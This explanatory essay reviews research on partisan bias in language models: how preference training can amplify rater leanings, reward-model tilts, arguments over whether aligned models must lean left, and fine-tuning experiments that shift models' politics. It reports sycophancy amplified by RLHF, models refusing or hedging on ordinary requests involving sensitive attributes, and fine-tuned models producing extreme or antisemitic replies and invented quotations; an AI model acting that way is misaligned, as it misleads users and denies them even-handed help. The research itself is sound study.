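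### Does alignment training hide partisan structure or remove it?

Tam argues that alignment training leaves partisan structure in the model but cuts its connection to what the model writes. To test this, Tam strengthened individual features while a base model and an aligned model generated text. The base model's writing became more partisan, while the aligned model's stayed balanced.

The aligned model clearly retains information about party, since the probe can read it from the hidden states. Alignment training seems to weaken the connection between this information and the model's output rather than cut it, as the argument claims. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the same aligned model along the whole partisan direction instead of a single feature, and the text became partisan. Some answers reversed their stance, and some included invented quotations from real politicians.

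Similar interventions work in other models. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, shifted the Political Compass answers of open aligned models in several languages, including English, French and Turkish. Political answers can therefore still be changed after alignment training, but the study didn't compare these models with base models, so it doesn't show what that training changed.

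The comparison with the base model has a more serious weakness, because Tam trained the probe only on the aligned version. The base model may represent party along a different direction, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores can't be interpreted as Republican or Democratic without training a separate probe on it. The wider spread could therefore reflect something other than politics, such as the fact that a base model continues an unfinished sentence while a chatbot treats it as a message to answer.

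A similar objection applies to the inactive policy features. Across all 84 prompts, the aligned model used only 244 features, compared with 706 in the base model, so most features stopped activating, political or not. The policy label is also rough. In the base model, the feature for social justice advocacy was active on prompts about abortion, but also on prompts about healthy breakfasts and car buying.

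The partisan score also reflects writing style. The aligned model's average score was 0.169, on the Republican side, although Tam judged its text neutral. The feature that contributed most to differences from the average tweet was linked to numbered lists and formal citations, which were more common in Republican tweets. A chatbot that writes in lists can therefore score as slightly Republican without favouring any Republican policy.

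Tam judged the text neutral by reading the answers, but the work on argument salience showed that an answer can present both sides and still emphasise one. All of this concerns a single model with 8 billion parameters, which Meta last updated in 2024. A stronger test would train separate probes on the base and aligned versions of several larger models, check whether the directions match, and measure the emphasis in the models' text.

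Not every bias is present before alignment training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examined how hints in a prompt change a model's answers. In four of the five base models, hints changed answers no more than about 4% as often as in the aligned versions. Alignment training strengthened the internal direction behind this behaviour three- to fivefold, whereas Tam found a narrower spread of partisan scores. The hints weren't about party, but the result is relevant to the large shifts that chatbots show when a user mentions being a conservative. A chatbot's default lean might begin in pre-training, while its tendency to follow the user's politics develops mainly afterwards.

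The two stages are also becoming harder to separate. Alibaba used earlier aligned models to filter the pre-training data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. A base model trained on such data could inherit a tilt from another model's alignment training, and when its base and aligned versions were compared, that tilt would wrongly appear to come from ordinary web text.

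## How can training for helpful, honest and harmless answers produce a partisan tilt?

Developers often describe the goal of alignment training as a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. None of these goals is explicitly partisan, but training toward them can produce a partisan tilt, perhaps partly because preference training can turn a slight lean among raters into a strong one in the model.

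### From raters' choices to rewards

A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, called its reward, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

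P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here exp(r) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. If A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. If raters choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The formula sets these odds equal to exp(r_A − r_B), so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. A reward model learns to give scores whose gaps fit the raters' choices.

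If raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, every rater might lean slightly toward A, or a fifth of them might always choose A while the rest split evenly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model to answer the objection that a large number of comparisons would dilute a minority's bias. Collecting more comparisons cancels out random errors but not a preference that many raters share. The paper is about raters in distress and its numbers are illustrative, but the argument would also apply to raters who share a political outlook.

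### How training enlarges a small preference

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to increase its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A larger β (beta), the weight of this penalty, keeps the model closer to its starting point. Some papers, including *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), define β the other way round, so that a larger value gives the reward more influence.

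Take a prompt with only two possible answers. Let q be the probability of answer A before training and p its probability afterwards. Training looks for the p that maximises

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − β·[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first two terms are the average reward. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. At the best value of p, a small change in p no longer improves the total. Setting the slope to zero gives

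p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of A by a factor that depends on the reward gap and β. The same holds for any number of answers, where the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on this result, so DPO aims for the same optimum.

Suppose A and B are two accurate answers about the minimum wage, A leans slightly left, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. The factor is then 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the trained model gives A.

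| β | Odds multiplied by | A starts at 30% | A starts at 50% | A starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 60% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 49% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 76% | 88% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 96% | 98% | 99% |

If raters prefer the left-leaning answer 60% of the time, a model that starts out even matches them at β = 1, but gives that answer about 88% of the time at β = 0.2 and about 98% at β = 0.1. Even a 51% preference would become about 60% at β = 0.1. The effect is the same in either political direction, so a 60% preference for the right-leaning answer would tilt the model just as far to the right.

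Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a model trained with RLHF reproduces the split in its raters' preferences only when β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 1 and the starting model treats the answers equally. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the model almost entirely disregards minority preferences. This can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, so better data about raters would not be enough to prevent it. Preference collapse could be one reason text-davinci-003's survey answers were far less divided than the public's.

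The tilt also depends on the starting model, because evenly split raters would not correct a lean it already had. The factor would be 1 whatever the value of β, so a model that began by giving the left-leaning answer 70% of the time would continue to do so.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The reward model captures those choices exactly.
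- Training reaches the optimum.
- The raters' preference points in the same political direction across many prompts.

Real training is more complicated than this example. Developers may stop training early, which reduces the distortion but, according to Xiao and colleagues, does not remove it. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards, so values from different projects aren't directly comparable. Most importantly, raters may be choosing answers for their accuracy, length or tone. In the preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues studied, both answers usually took the same stance, which leaves little political preference to amplify. The example shows a possible mechanism, not a measured cause of any chatbot's tilt.

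The same formula applies to sycophancy. Raters may find an answer more helpful when it agrees with what the user already believes, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses how preference training can make a model more likely to agree with false beliefs. The paper doesn't deal with political opinions, but something similar might explain why chatbots move so far to the right when a user mentions being a conservative Republican.

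### Which opinions reward models favour

Amplification requires an initial lean. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for one in the reward models available at the time. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. Examples in MIT News' *Study* include statements that the law should require paid family leave and that employers should decide.

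Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. The lean was stronger in the larger models, but the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

These results don't show that the raters were left-wing. GPT-3.5 might have written the left-leaning statements in a style that reward models score highly, despite the instruction to keep the pairs similar. The reward models could also have inherited the lean from the language models they were built on, as Christian and colleagues later found for other values. The study also did not use the reward models to train a chatbot.

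A second study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), found a different pattern. It put 493 OpinionQA questions to seven open reward models and turned their scores for the possible answers into probabilities. These probabilities were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. They were also relatively close to the answers of people with incomes below $30,000, and further from those of groups with more extreme political ideologies. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of groups from closest to furthest was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67.

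People from the South with little formal education are not an obviously left-wing group. But near-random answers can produce such a ranking, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for the base models in the original OpinionQA study. A reward model that gives every option a similar score would be close to random.

Elle's method of turning scores into probabilities is equivalent to training with β = 1 from a starting point of equal probabilities. At a lower β, the same scores would produce a much more one-sided model. A reward model can therefore look moderate on a survey and still push a chatbot firmly in one direction. Both studies included a reward model called UltraRM, and their findings are compatible, because a model can have a small but consistent preference for left-leaning statements without answering surveys as liberals do.

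Elle also told the reward models whose views to represent, for example by asking them to answer as a member of a particular group. This had very little effect, and most models matched a group's views better without the instruction. A developer probably can't correct a reward model's leanings just by adding a sentence to its prompt.

### Rewarding truth instead of preferences

Human preferences are subjective, so Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. A typical statement is that the British Museum is in London. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each dataset.

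In 11 of the 12 cases, the reward models gave higher average scores to left-leaning political statements. The lean was usually stronger in larger models. This comparison is fairer than the one between the three earlier models, because these models all came from one family and used the same datasets.

The researchers checked whether political material in the datasets could explain the result. A keyword search, followed by manual labelling, found some political content in about 2% of the dataset of common falsehoods and in less than 1% of the others. The science dataset had 35 examples about climate change, and the Wikipedia dataset had 10 about politicians. A second check, in which GPT-3.5 read 1,000 examples from each dataset, also found little political content. Before training the models, the team removed the political examples they had found.

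Style may explain the lean on the 4,000 generated facts. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model might penalise both. A very simple model that used only short sequences of words reproduced the lean on those facts, but it did not reproduce the pattern on the other three datasets.

The lean varied a lot by topic. The figures below are the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones, calculated by adding the study's overall effect to its adjustment for each topic. A negative figure means the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on average. The two columns use different scales, so figures can be compared only within a column.

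| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Infrastructure | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of reward model slightly preferred right-leaning statements on taxation. On the death penalty, only those trained on truthfulness did.

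The results by topic only weakly support the conclusion that truth leans left. Scientific evidence bears most directly on climate change, where the truth-trained models showed only a small lean. Their largest lean was on labor unions, and most disputes about unions are over competing interests and values, which a dataset of simple facts can't settle.

Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause of the lean. It may come from Pythia's pre-training text, in which Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The lean's growth with model size fits this explanation. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma models over words like "freedom" and "love" also tended to grow with size. Training the same models to reward false statements could test the explanation. The lean should reverse if the truth training caused it, but might stay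 on the left if the models inherited it from pre-training.

### Hagendorff's argument that a left lean is inevitable

Some researchers think a left lean is a natural result of alignment and not a defect. The most direct case comes from Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, who argues that models trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias". The argument has four main premises:

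1. Alignment guidelines stress avoiding harm and treating people fairly, which are central to progressive morality. They leave out values that conservatives stress more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity.
2. Left-leaning people and governments do better by these ethical standards. Hagendorff cites research that links liberals with openness and reflective thinking, conservatives with rigidity and prejudice, and left-wing governments with less militarisation, lower inequality and better public health.
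3. An honest model follows the best available evidence, and people on the far right are more likely to reject that evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines.
4. The lean seems to enter during alignment training, not through text from the internet.

Hagendorff concludes that researchers who treat the partisan tilt as a problem are in effect arguing against alignment, and that trying to remove the tilt may make models less truthful or more harmful.

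Helpfulness plays little part in the argument. A helpful model writes a good speech for a conservative who asks for one, and it can do so without saying anything false or harmful. Even if all four premises were true, they would mainly explain a model's default opinions and would not justify giving one side worse help.

#### Are harm and fairness partisan values?

People on both sides of most disputes appeal to harm. Opponents of abortion say that it kills a child, while supporters of abortion rights say that bans endanger women. In the gun debate, one side points to shootings and the other to people who need a weapon to defend themselves. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle either dispute until someone decides which harms count and how much. Fairness also needs interpreting, since it can mean more equal outcomes or the same rules for everyone.

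Hagendorff is more convincing when describing what companies do in practice. Developers have often interpreted harmlessness as a set of rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which progressives have particularly emphasised. But a company can choose a different interpretation. Anthropic trains Claude to respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive ones, which seems to contradict the claim that developers leave conservative values out altogether.

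Evidence from Switzerland also suggests that the lean depends on how a question presents the issue. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models leaned left on the general principles in the smartvote questionnaire but moved toward the centre-right on real referendums, which were about specific bills with consequences for the budget. The paper suggests that models reject more proposals once a question states the costs. Grok and Mistral rejected left-wing and right-wing proposals at similar rates, so they appeared to move right mainly because Swiss left-wing parties more often campaign for change.

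If concern for harm required a model to lean left, the model should still lean left when a proposal's consequences become concrete. These results fit better with a preference for proposals that sound good in the abstract, although the results come from a single country.

#### Do the generalisations about conservatives hold?

Hagendorff supports most of the claims about personality with a single citation each. These claims describe differences between group averages, so they are weak evidence about any particular conservative. Even Hagendorff words some of the claims about governments tentatively, such as the one linking Republican dominance to higher carbon emissions.

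The evidence about governments is also hard to interpret. Places that elect left-wing governments differ from others in wealth, history and much else, so better health there may have other causes. The list of outcomes favours the left because it includes lower inequality and more redistribution but not outcomes such as economic growth or lower taxes. The evidence also leaves out communist dictatorships, whose record would make a general link between the left and less harm much harder to defend.

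But even accurate generalisations would not establish the conclusion, because whether a policy causes harm doesn't depend on its supporters' personalities. A tax cut isn't worse because its supporters score lower on a test of openness, and a request to be harmless doesn't teach a model to judge policies that way. This is the weakest part of the argument, and the rest doesn't depend on it.

#### Does truth have a party?

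Honest answers currently produce a partisan tilt on some questions. For example, a chatbot that accurately reports the evidence for human-caused climate change will contradict more Republicans than Democrats. A model that gave false claims equal weight to look neutral would be less honest, and Hagendorff is right to count that as a real drawback. Whether fairness requires following the evidence even when the result looks one-sided is a separate question.

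However, facts settle only some political questions. Climate science can show that emissions warm the planet, but not whether a country should respond with a carbon tax, nuclear power or adaptation. Much of the disagreement over abortion, the death penalty and the size of the state is about values. Honesty may also require a model to present the better conservative arguments accurately, and leaving them out does not make a reply more truthful.

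The party that benefits from a fact can also change. Economists' evidence against tariffs once supported the position of most Republican politicians, but it now conflicts with the policies of a Republican president. A model that kept reporting the same evidence would seem to have moved left.

Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that making models more truthful increases their left-leaning bias, probably because the models' answers reflect the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate. Fulay and colleagues' results by topic don't fit that explanation well.

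#### Does the lean enter during alignment training?

Training for helpful, honest and harmless answers explains part of the tilt, but probably not all of it. The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished model, though weakly on some issues. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found a similar pattern in models' policy recommendations for the United States. GPT-4o mini labelled most recommendations from both base and chat models as left-leaning, and the skew was generally milder in the base models. Alignment training may therefore have strengthened an existing lean.

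Other evidence points to alignment training. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* reports that Chinese and Western models give similar answers when questioned in German. The models probably learned from different text, so the paper presents preference training as the leading explanation for the similarity. This is an inference, because the study did not vary the training. The models' pre-training text could also overlap more than their countries of origin suggest, particularly in German.

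*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models in English and Chinese and traced a related bias to post-training. Alignment shifts models toward socially desirable attitudes and reduces the range of human attitudes they can reproduce. That shift could look like a left lean on surveys where the kinder-sounding answer is also the progressive one. The researchers could not tell whether fine-tuning, RLHF or DPO was responsible, because companies don't publish their full training recipes.

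#### Replies to the argument

Hagendorff's paper doesn't seem to have received a direct published reply. The strongest answer comes from Tam, whose results for a Llama model suggest that a model can follow alignment norms without favoring a political side. Meta had aligned that model with fine-tuning, DPO and a step that keeps only the best of several sampled answers.

Tam argues that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of forced-choice tests, which leave no room for a balanced answer. A model's forced choice may match a liberal position without reflecting any general preference for liberal policies.

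This is a good objection to the word "necessarily", because a balanced answer about abortion is neither dishonest nor obviously harmful. But the objection doesn't explain the whole tilt, since models also lean left in some free-writing tests.

Differences between models are also evidence that a partisan tilt is not inevitable. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-play conversations and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not statistically different from zero.

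Hagendorff could reply that Grok is less well aligned than the others, but no result could contradict the theory if only left-leaning models count as properly aligned. A fair test would measure harmlessness and honesty using non-political questions, then check whether the models that score highest also lean furthest left.

These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the argument. Developers can't define harm or fairness without making value judgments, and the definitions they have chosen may well push models to the left on some subjects. That is a reason to examine each rule and its effects, but it doesn't show that every honest and harmless model must lean left, or that reducing a lean must make a model worse.

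### Could training against bigotry make models wary of conservatives?

Harmlessness training might also tilt a model by accident. The following explanation is a hypothesis, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Developers train chatbots not to produce racist and other hateful text. On the web, such text often appears alongside ordinary conservative politics. A forum post full of slurs might also praise Donald Trump or link to a mainstream Republican website. If a model has learned these associations, training it to avoid the slurs could also make it more likely to avoid ordinary conservative positions, such as support for lower immigration. This hypothesis also assumes that far-left extremists less often mix threats with praise for mainstream Democrats, so the training affects Democratic positions less.

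Some evidence suggests that caution can spread in this way. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested three open models on questions about people with sensitive attributes, such as sexual orientation. Some questions gave too little information to answer, while others made the answer clear. The models usually did worse when the answer was clear, which suggests that they sometimes refused to answer because a sensitive attribute was present.

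In Elle's example of this kind of question, a Christian and a Muslim flee the scene of a bombing, and the Christian later confesses. A model that still answers "unknown" when asked who planted the bomb is cautious but wrong. Elle's reward models varied widely on such questions. Two tended to prefer "unknown", while another never chose it. Neither study shows that this caution affects conservative opinions more than liberal ones.

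If wariness of bigotry makes models lean left, the lean should be strongest on subjects close to common forms of bigotry, such as immigration, race and gender, and weaker on taxes. This partly matches the results of Amayuelas and colleagues, whose models were least even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change. It doesn't match the results of Fulay and colleagues, whose preference-trained reward models leaned left about four times as much on climate change as on immigration, and more on infrastructure than on LGBTQ+ rights. Wariness of bigotry can't easily explain a preference about infrastructure, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of the lean in those models.

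An experiment could test this hypothesis by fine-tuning three copies of one base model. The first would be trained on ordinary examples, the second on those examples plus refusals of hateful requests, and the third on all of these plus helpful answers to ordinary conservative requests about immigration and gender. If the hypothesis is right, the second copy should be less willing than the first to help with ordinary conservative requests about immigration and gender, but about as willing to help with those about taxes. The third should show a smaller drop in willingness than the second.

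## What happens when a model is deliberately trained toward one viewpoint?

Fine-tuning can make a model express a chosen group's views, sometimes with only a few hundred examples. A developer might do this to represent several parties accurately, or to suit an owner's politics, which one researcher suspects happened with Grok. The training can also change the model's answers on subjects the examples didn't cover.

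### One model for every Swiss party

Stammbach and colleagues wanted a model that could state each Swiss party's position accurately, since ChatGPT gave almost the same answer for all of them. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on comments that candidates wrote on smartvote. Each prompt specified the party, the policy question and a language. About three-quarters of the comments were in German, and most of the rest were in French.

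Early trials with DPO and RLHF gave poor results, so the team used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation and preference training in one step. Training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

imitation loss + λ × [−ln(R / (1 + R))]

The imitation loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred comment. R is the odds of the preferred comment divided by the odds of the rejected one, where a comment with probability P has odds of P/(1 − P). The number λ sets how much the comparison counts. The expression in brackets is 0.69 when the two comments have equal odds (R = 1), 0.22 when the preferred comment has four times the odds of the rejected one (R = 4), and 1.61 when it has a quarter of the odds (R = 1/4).

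Both comments in a pair answer the same question in the same language, so the model has to learn how the parties differ. This could exaggerate small differences, because a Green candidate's comment can be the rejected answer for the Social Democrats even when the two parties agree.

The team tested the model on policy questions outside its training data. Its answers for different parties shared about half as many words as ChatGPT's did. When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunity, the model answered for the centre-right FDP that schools are the cantons' responsibility, and for the Swiss People's Party that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution.

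The next table compares the models' answers with candidates' real comments. The measure, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean the two sets of texts are more alike.

| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, no extra training | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, imitation only | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT with example comments in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

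Similar style also raises MAUVE scores, and a model trained on candidates' short comments will sound like a candidate. Human judgments are better evidence of accuracy. A Swiss political science graduate compared pairs of answers and preferred the ORPO model's in about 60% of cases. The ORPO model won 60% of the comparisons decided by accuracy, but only 44% of those decided by nuance. These two figures come from just 62 comparisons and suggest a modest gain in accuracy over commercial models that are now well out of date.

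### Balanced overviews from party answers

Stammbach and colleagues also used the trained model to produce neutral summaries. The model answers a question once for each party, and GPT-4o then summarises all the answers.

For comparison, they gave GPT-4o the answers that ChatGPT had written for each party on educational opportunity. The resulting summary incorrectly described "a broad consensus among major political parties" for more state action. The summary based on the trained model's answers included the views that schools are a matter for the cantons and that current opportunities are already sufficient.

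The example shows that a summary can only be as balanced as the answers it draws on. Even the better summary attributes positions only to "some parties" and "others", so a voter can't tell which parties hold which position. GPT-4o also determines how much space each position receives, and it had the largest elaboration tilt in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study. Stammbach and colleagues illustrate the procedure with this one question and don't measure the balance of its summaries. They also warn that the model sometimes invents positions and that parties may have changed their views since the comments were written, between 2015 and 2023.

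### Left and right training in five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, trained models toward the left or the right in English and tested whether their answers also changed in German, French, Spanish and Italian. Before training, the models' answers barely differed between languages. A model could have one set of opinions for all five languages, or separate sets that happen to match. Training only in English can distinguish these explanations, because separate opinions in the other languages should not change.

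The team used DPO to train left-wing and right-wing versions of two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. The training statements came from election manifestos in seven English-speaking countries, 5,000 from the left and 5,000 from the right. For the left-wing versions, the preferred responses agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The right-wing versions had the opposite preferences. The team tested the models on the same 239 voting-advice statements that Ceron and colleagues used.

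Both models moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues tested. They moved much further to the right than to the left, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models' left-leaning starting point. The shifts were nearly the same in all five languages. Only the right-trained Llama model showed a significant difference between languages, and only on the welfare state.

The models therefore seem to share political opinions across these languages, so a developer who adjusts a model in English should expect similar changes in French or German. The study doesn't cover languages with less training data, such as Thai or Swahili, where the transfer could be weaker. The training also made answers in languages other than English less usable. In French, the share of replies that clearly agreed or disagreed with the statement fell from 98% before training to 87% afterwards,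 although the 98% includes models that the team did not train.

Training on agree-or-disagree questions changed the models' free writing less than their questionnaire answers. When Weeber and colleagues asked for short opinionated texts, the models trained toward right-leaning views wrote the least left-leaning texts, but nearly all versions of the models still leaned left. A developer who measured success only with a questionnaire would overestimate the change.

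### Training on one topic can change answers on others

The manifestos covered many policy areas, so a general shift was to be expected. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained each model on openly political examples about a single topic, such as crime, race or the economy. Right-wing examples on one topic also moved the model's answers to the right on the other five.

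Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside four small Llama and Qwen models. For each of six topics, they trained a left-wing and a right-wing version of each model and compared how strongly individual neurons responded in the two. About 4% of neurons differed noticeably on all six topics. When they copied the activity of these "general political neurons" from a right-trained model into the original model, its answers moved to the right on every topic.

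If the same neurons influence many topics, preventing training from changing them should limit the spread. The team froze them while training Llama 3.1 8B on right-wing examples. Averaged over the six training topics, the shift on other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a reduction of about a third, but the paper reports roughly 20%, apparently because it uses the absolute drop of 0.21. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't help, which is good evidence that the selected neurons matter. But they explain only part of the spread, since two-thirds of it remained. The judge also had to label every answer left or right, with no neutral option, so a small change in emphasis could count as a complete reversal.

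Training a model toward one viewpoint may affect it less on topics further from the training topic. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further from politics, but their behaviour still changed on a test of gender bias.

### Two hundred economics answers

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether respectable material on a narrow subject could have political effects, as a developer would expect of openly partisan examples. They call the result ideological generalisation, a shift in a model's views on many topics after fine-tuning on slanted material about one topic.

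The researchers wrote 200 technical questions about economics, and a Claude model answered each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The instructions required dry academic prose and ruled out parties, politicians, culture-war topics and moral appeals to fairness or freedom. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses the efficiency costs of taxing capital, the left-leaning one stresses the concentration of wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against equity. All the answers passed OpenAI's moderation checks. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on the answers from each perspective.

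Graham and colleagues define two properties of the resulting shift:

- Breadth is the range of topics outside the training data on which the model's political lean changes. For each prompt, the shift is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's. A topic counts if its average shift is significantly different from zero.
- Amplification is the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from simply showing the original model a few of the training examples in its prompt.

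GPT-4.1 also scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), with 0.5 as neutral. The table shows the shifts on ten topics. Negative numbers mean a move to the right.

| Topic | Right-trained | Left-trained | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Politics outside the West | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
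| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Personal relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The shifts also extended to everyday subjects. On food and drink, the right-trained model moved by −0.11 and the left-trained one by +0.14. On questions that should have no political content, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, the shifts were only −0.02 and +0.05.

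When the team rewrote the same answers in the friendly style of a chatbot, the average shift over the ten topics shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-trained model and from +0.20 to +0.16 for the left-trained one.

Judges from other model families gave very similar results, as did tests without a judge. On the Pew questions in OpinionQA, the original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047. This gap grew to 0.072 after left-leaning training and shrank to 0.008 after right-leaning training. The direction of the effect is therefore well supported for GPT-4.1, but its exact size is less certain because the team trained each version only once, and a second run on the same data might give somewhat different results.

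### The balanced control moved right

The model trained on balanced answers also shifted right on all ten topics, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to GPT-4.1's usual views.

The original model scored 0.58 on these topics, slightly left of neutral, and balanced training brought it to 0.53. A possible and less surprising interpretation is that the model learned to weigh both sides and carried that habit over to other subjects. The Political Compass results, where negative scores are left-wing or libertarian, are compatible with this reading.

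| Version of GPT-4.1 | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −8.38 | −8.10 |
| Balanced economics | −3.50 | −5.74 |
| Right-leaning economics | −4.00 | −6.62 |
| Left-leaning economics | −10.00 | −9.49 |

On this test, the balanced training moved the model further right than the right-leaning training did, but its answers still leaned left and libertarian.

The same thing happened when the team repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The average shift was −0.04 after right-leaning training, +0.09 after left-leaning training and −0.06 after balanced training. Gemma's small move to the right after right-leaning training is weak evidence of a right-wing ideology, because balanced training moved it further right. The gap between the left-trained and right-trained versions is the clearest evidence, because their training used the same questions and differed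 only in the slant of the answers.

### Extreme answers

Graham and colleagues also used 85 prompts meant to draw out extreme right-wing views, on subjects such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 for extreme left-wing views, such as excuses for communist atrocities. A judge scored each reply from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
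|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Some of the replies were alarming. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained economics model attributed remaining inequalities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-trained one argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

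An average of 0.28 can come from a model that sometimes endorses extreme views, or from one that gives neutral explanations where the original model would have objected. Under the judge's instructions, a reply scores below 0.2 only if it actively argues against the extreme view. A brief refusal scores between 0.2 and 0.4, and a neutral or evasive reply between 0.4 and 0.6.

The balanced control scored as high as the right-trained model on the right-wing prompts, which suggests that much of the increase has nothing to do with ideology. In a rerun with more replies per prompt, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-trained model 0.40, so more than half of the increase also appeared in the model trained without slanted answers. Training on any set of detached academic answers may make a model less likely to object to a premise. The right-trained economics model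 also scored slightly higher on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones, which a simple shift to the right would not explain.

### Country music and workplace policy

Another pair of datasets consisted of 100 short questions about music, such as whether the model prefers country or hip-hop, and had no policy content. The right-coded answers favoured country, and the left-coded ones favoured hip-hop, pop and indie.

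Training on the right-coded music answers moved the model by −0.22 on average over the ten topics, slightly more than training on the economics answers did. On the Political Compass, the model went from the left-libertarian corner to +3.38 on the economic axis and +6.10 on the social one. On a German voting-advice quiz, its closest match was the AfD, the furthest-right party in the Bundestag, with 89% of the available points. It also produced some of the most extreme replies, including an antisemitic claim about Jewish power in Congress.

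The right-coded model's example answer about what music to play for children recommends Johnny Cash and "lyrics that aren't filthy". Besides a preference for certain songs, this implies a moral outlook and a particular kind of speaker, which may be what the model generalised.

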